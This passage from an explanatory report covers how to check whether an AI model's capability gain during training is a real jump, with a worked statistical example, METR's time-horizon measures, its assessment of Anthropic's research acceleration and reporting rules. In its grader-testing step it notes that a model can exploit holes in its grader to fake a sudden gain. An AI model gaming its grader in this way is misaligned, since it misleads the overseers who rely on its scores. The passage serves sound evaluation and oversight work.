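1. **Fix the conditions before looking at any results.** Choose the problems, prompts, tools, time limit and number of tokens, and write them down. Include problems that the earlier checkpoint solved as well as ones it failed. If the later checkpoint gets a better agent system, give the earlier one the same system.

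2. **Run several checkpoints.** Use at least four or five from before the suspected jump and one or two from after it, spaced by the amount of training rather than by date. Each run should use one checkpoint from start to finish. If a newer version becomes available halfway through, it gets its own run.

3. **Repeat every run.** Two runs of the same checkpoint will solve somewhat different problems, and the difference between them shows how much of a gain could be luck. Small gains are especially unreliable. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, and the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

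4. **Give partial credit as well as full credit.** Before the test, a mathematician can divide each known proof into lemmas and count how many the model proves. For open problems this is harder, and counting whatever statements the model chooses to prove won't work, since Jenne and colleagues found that this number didn't predict whether the next model would succeed. If complete proofs jump while partial credit rises steadily, the scoring probably explains the suddenness.

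5. **Rule out leaked answers.** List the data that entered training between the two checkpoints and search it for the problems, their solutions and close variants. The data may include conversations with users, which is the unresolved question about the Navier–Stokes proof. Include some new problems whose answers nobody has published.

6. **Test the grader.** Run the same version of it on the old and new outputs. Then have a person read some of the newly accepted proofs, because a model that finds a hole in its grader also produces a sudden gain. The kernel bugs of July 2026 show that this can happen even in Lean. For the same reason, a rise in the reward during training is weaker evidence than a rise on a separate test with a different grader.

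7. **Compare the gain with the earlier trend.** Fit more than one kind of curve to the earlier checkpoints and see what each predicts for the new one. If the new score falls within the range of predictions, the model has improved but has not jumped.

A developer that can't run all of this should probably reduce the number of problems before dropping older checkpoints or repeats. Testing five checkpoints on 30 problems can reveal a trend that testing a single checkpoint on 300 problems can't.

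### A worked example with 68 problems

Suppose a developer gives 68 problems to two neighbouring checkpoints, with one attempt each. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Later checkpoint solves it | Later checkpoint fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier checkpoint solves it** | 5 | 2 |
| **Earlier checkpoint fails** | 15 | 46 |

The earlier checkpoint solves 7 problems and the later one 20. The later checkpoint gains 15 problems and loses 2 that the earlier one solved. Both counts matter equally, though an announcement might mention only the 15. If two equally good checkpoints each had a 30% chance of solving each problem, we would expect about 14 gained and 14 lost from luck alone.

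A paired test uses only the 17 problems on which the two disagree. If the checkpoints were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at most 2 losses in 17 is

(1 + 17 + 136) / 2¹⁷ = 154 / 131,072 ≈ 0.0012.

The numbers in the bracket count the ways to have no losses, one loss and two losses. Doubling the result to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.002. Luck alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about once in 425 tests. The net gain is 13 problems, or 19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 30 points.

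The calculation assumes that the problems are independent. If ten of the 15 new solutions use the same trick on variants of one problem, the evidence is much weaker. It also assumes that the developer chose the two checkpoints in advance. A developer who saves 20 checkpoints can compare 19 neighbouring pairs and report the most impressive result. A simple correction for this multiplies the p-value by 19, which raises it to about 0.045 and makes the result borderline.

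Even a tiny p-value shows only that the later checkpoint is better, which we expect from training. To call the gain a jump, we need to compare it with the earlier trend. Suppose five evenly spaced checkpoints, the last of which is the earlier checkpoint above, solved 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 problems. A straight line through these scores predicts about 8 for the next checkpoint. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly and then speeds up, predicts about 12. The actual score of 20 is well above both.

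Five scores are too few to show which curve is right, so the developer should repeat all the runs and then test the next checkpoint. If it solves 21 or 22 problems, the gain was probably a single step and the old pace then resumed. If it solves 30, the pace may have changed. The repeats should cover all 68 problems, not only the 15 new successes, some of which were probably lucky.

### What time horizons can detect

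METR's best-known measure compares models by their 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then runs the models on the same tasks. Models are usually much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

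According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.6-fold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had since reached 27 hours for public models. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the recent measurements use new and harder tasks. METR had the same problem in January, when it changed its task set without retesting the models from before 2023 and had to join old and new estimates to draw the full trend.

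Estimates of a single model's horizon are very imprecise. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is 11 times the lower, an increase that would have taken almost two years at the old doubling time, so one such estimate is too imprecise to detect a jump between checkpoints a week apart. Two models tested on the same tasks are easier to compare, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both.

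A time horizon also depends on the kind of work being measured. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A 99% horizon would matter more for long proofs, but METR doesn't report one because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

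Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between such tests and real work is large and growing. His main evidence comes from inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A 50% horizon on this work would therefore be no more than a few hours, far below METR's 27 hours. The tasks and models differ, so both figures can be right. Still, even on this messy work, success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

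### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest thing to outside confirmation of faster progress inside a company came from METR on November 5. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

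METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

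The answer also depends on the method, which the confidence interval doesn't capture. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave values between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the early scores were too low, the early trend and the apparent acceleration could both be wrong.

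METR could also see unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Adding the newest models raised an earlier estimate, published with the model Haiku 5.5, from 1.7 to 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Estimates based only on public releases can therefore understate a recent speed-up.

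These figures show a faster pace over a year, across several models. They don't show a sudden jump in any one training run. They also cover only Anthropic, so they can't confirm what OpenAI said about its August model.

METR was less certain about what caused the acceleration. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, company staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that even a true fourfold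 speed-up of people's work would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast, partly because progress also depends on things like computing power for experiments.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Infobae reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But if AI takes over more of the research, progress could speed up further and the estimate would soon be too low.

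Readers can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the company removed the details because they were commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster.

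Both reasons are plausible, but they mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement. The assessment is still much better evidence than a company's own statement, because METR chose its conclusions independently and could disclose when one depended on something the public couldn't see. It would be better still if companies let outsiders publish scores for a fixed set of problems at each checkpoint. A list of scores reveals far less about how to train a model than an explanation of why the scores rose.

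### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Redwood Research describes as AI progress at twice the earlier pace. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall factor above two was plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

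The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful when the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic could truthfully write "not yet by a factor of 2" about its central estimate, but "about 2, and possibly above it" would have been more informative. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

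In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and judged that Anthropic had probably passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

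Five days after METR's papers, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this, since the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and does not measure a jump that has already happened.

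### What developers have to report

Company policies largely determine what happens when a jump appears before release. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can block big capability advances. thezvi reads the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports policy analyst Nathan Calvin's objection that a separate compliance framework contains no binding rules on using models inside the company. Internal use matters because a model in training can do important work, including mathematics, long before its release.

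California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers the internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but a sudden rise in test scores doesn't count as one. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ training operations, or when the developer learns that it will, regardless of what the model can do.

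Outside testing is mostly voluntary. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that rules for independent audits are slowly taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. For now, companies decide how much access groups such as METR get. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to its employees'.

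OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* that the law should require laboratories to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Such a rule could cover sudden gains during training if it also required scores from fixed tests at regular checkpoints. OpenAI told the public about its Navier–Stokes model 11 days after training began, but it chose when to make the announcement and did not include these scores.
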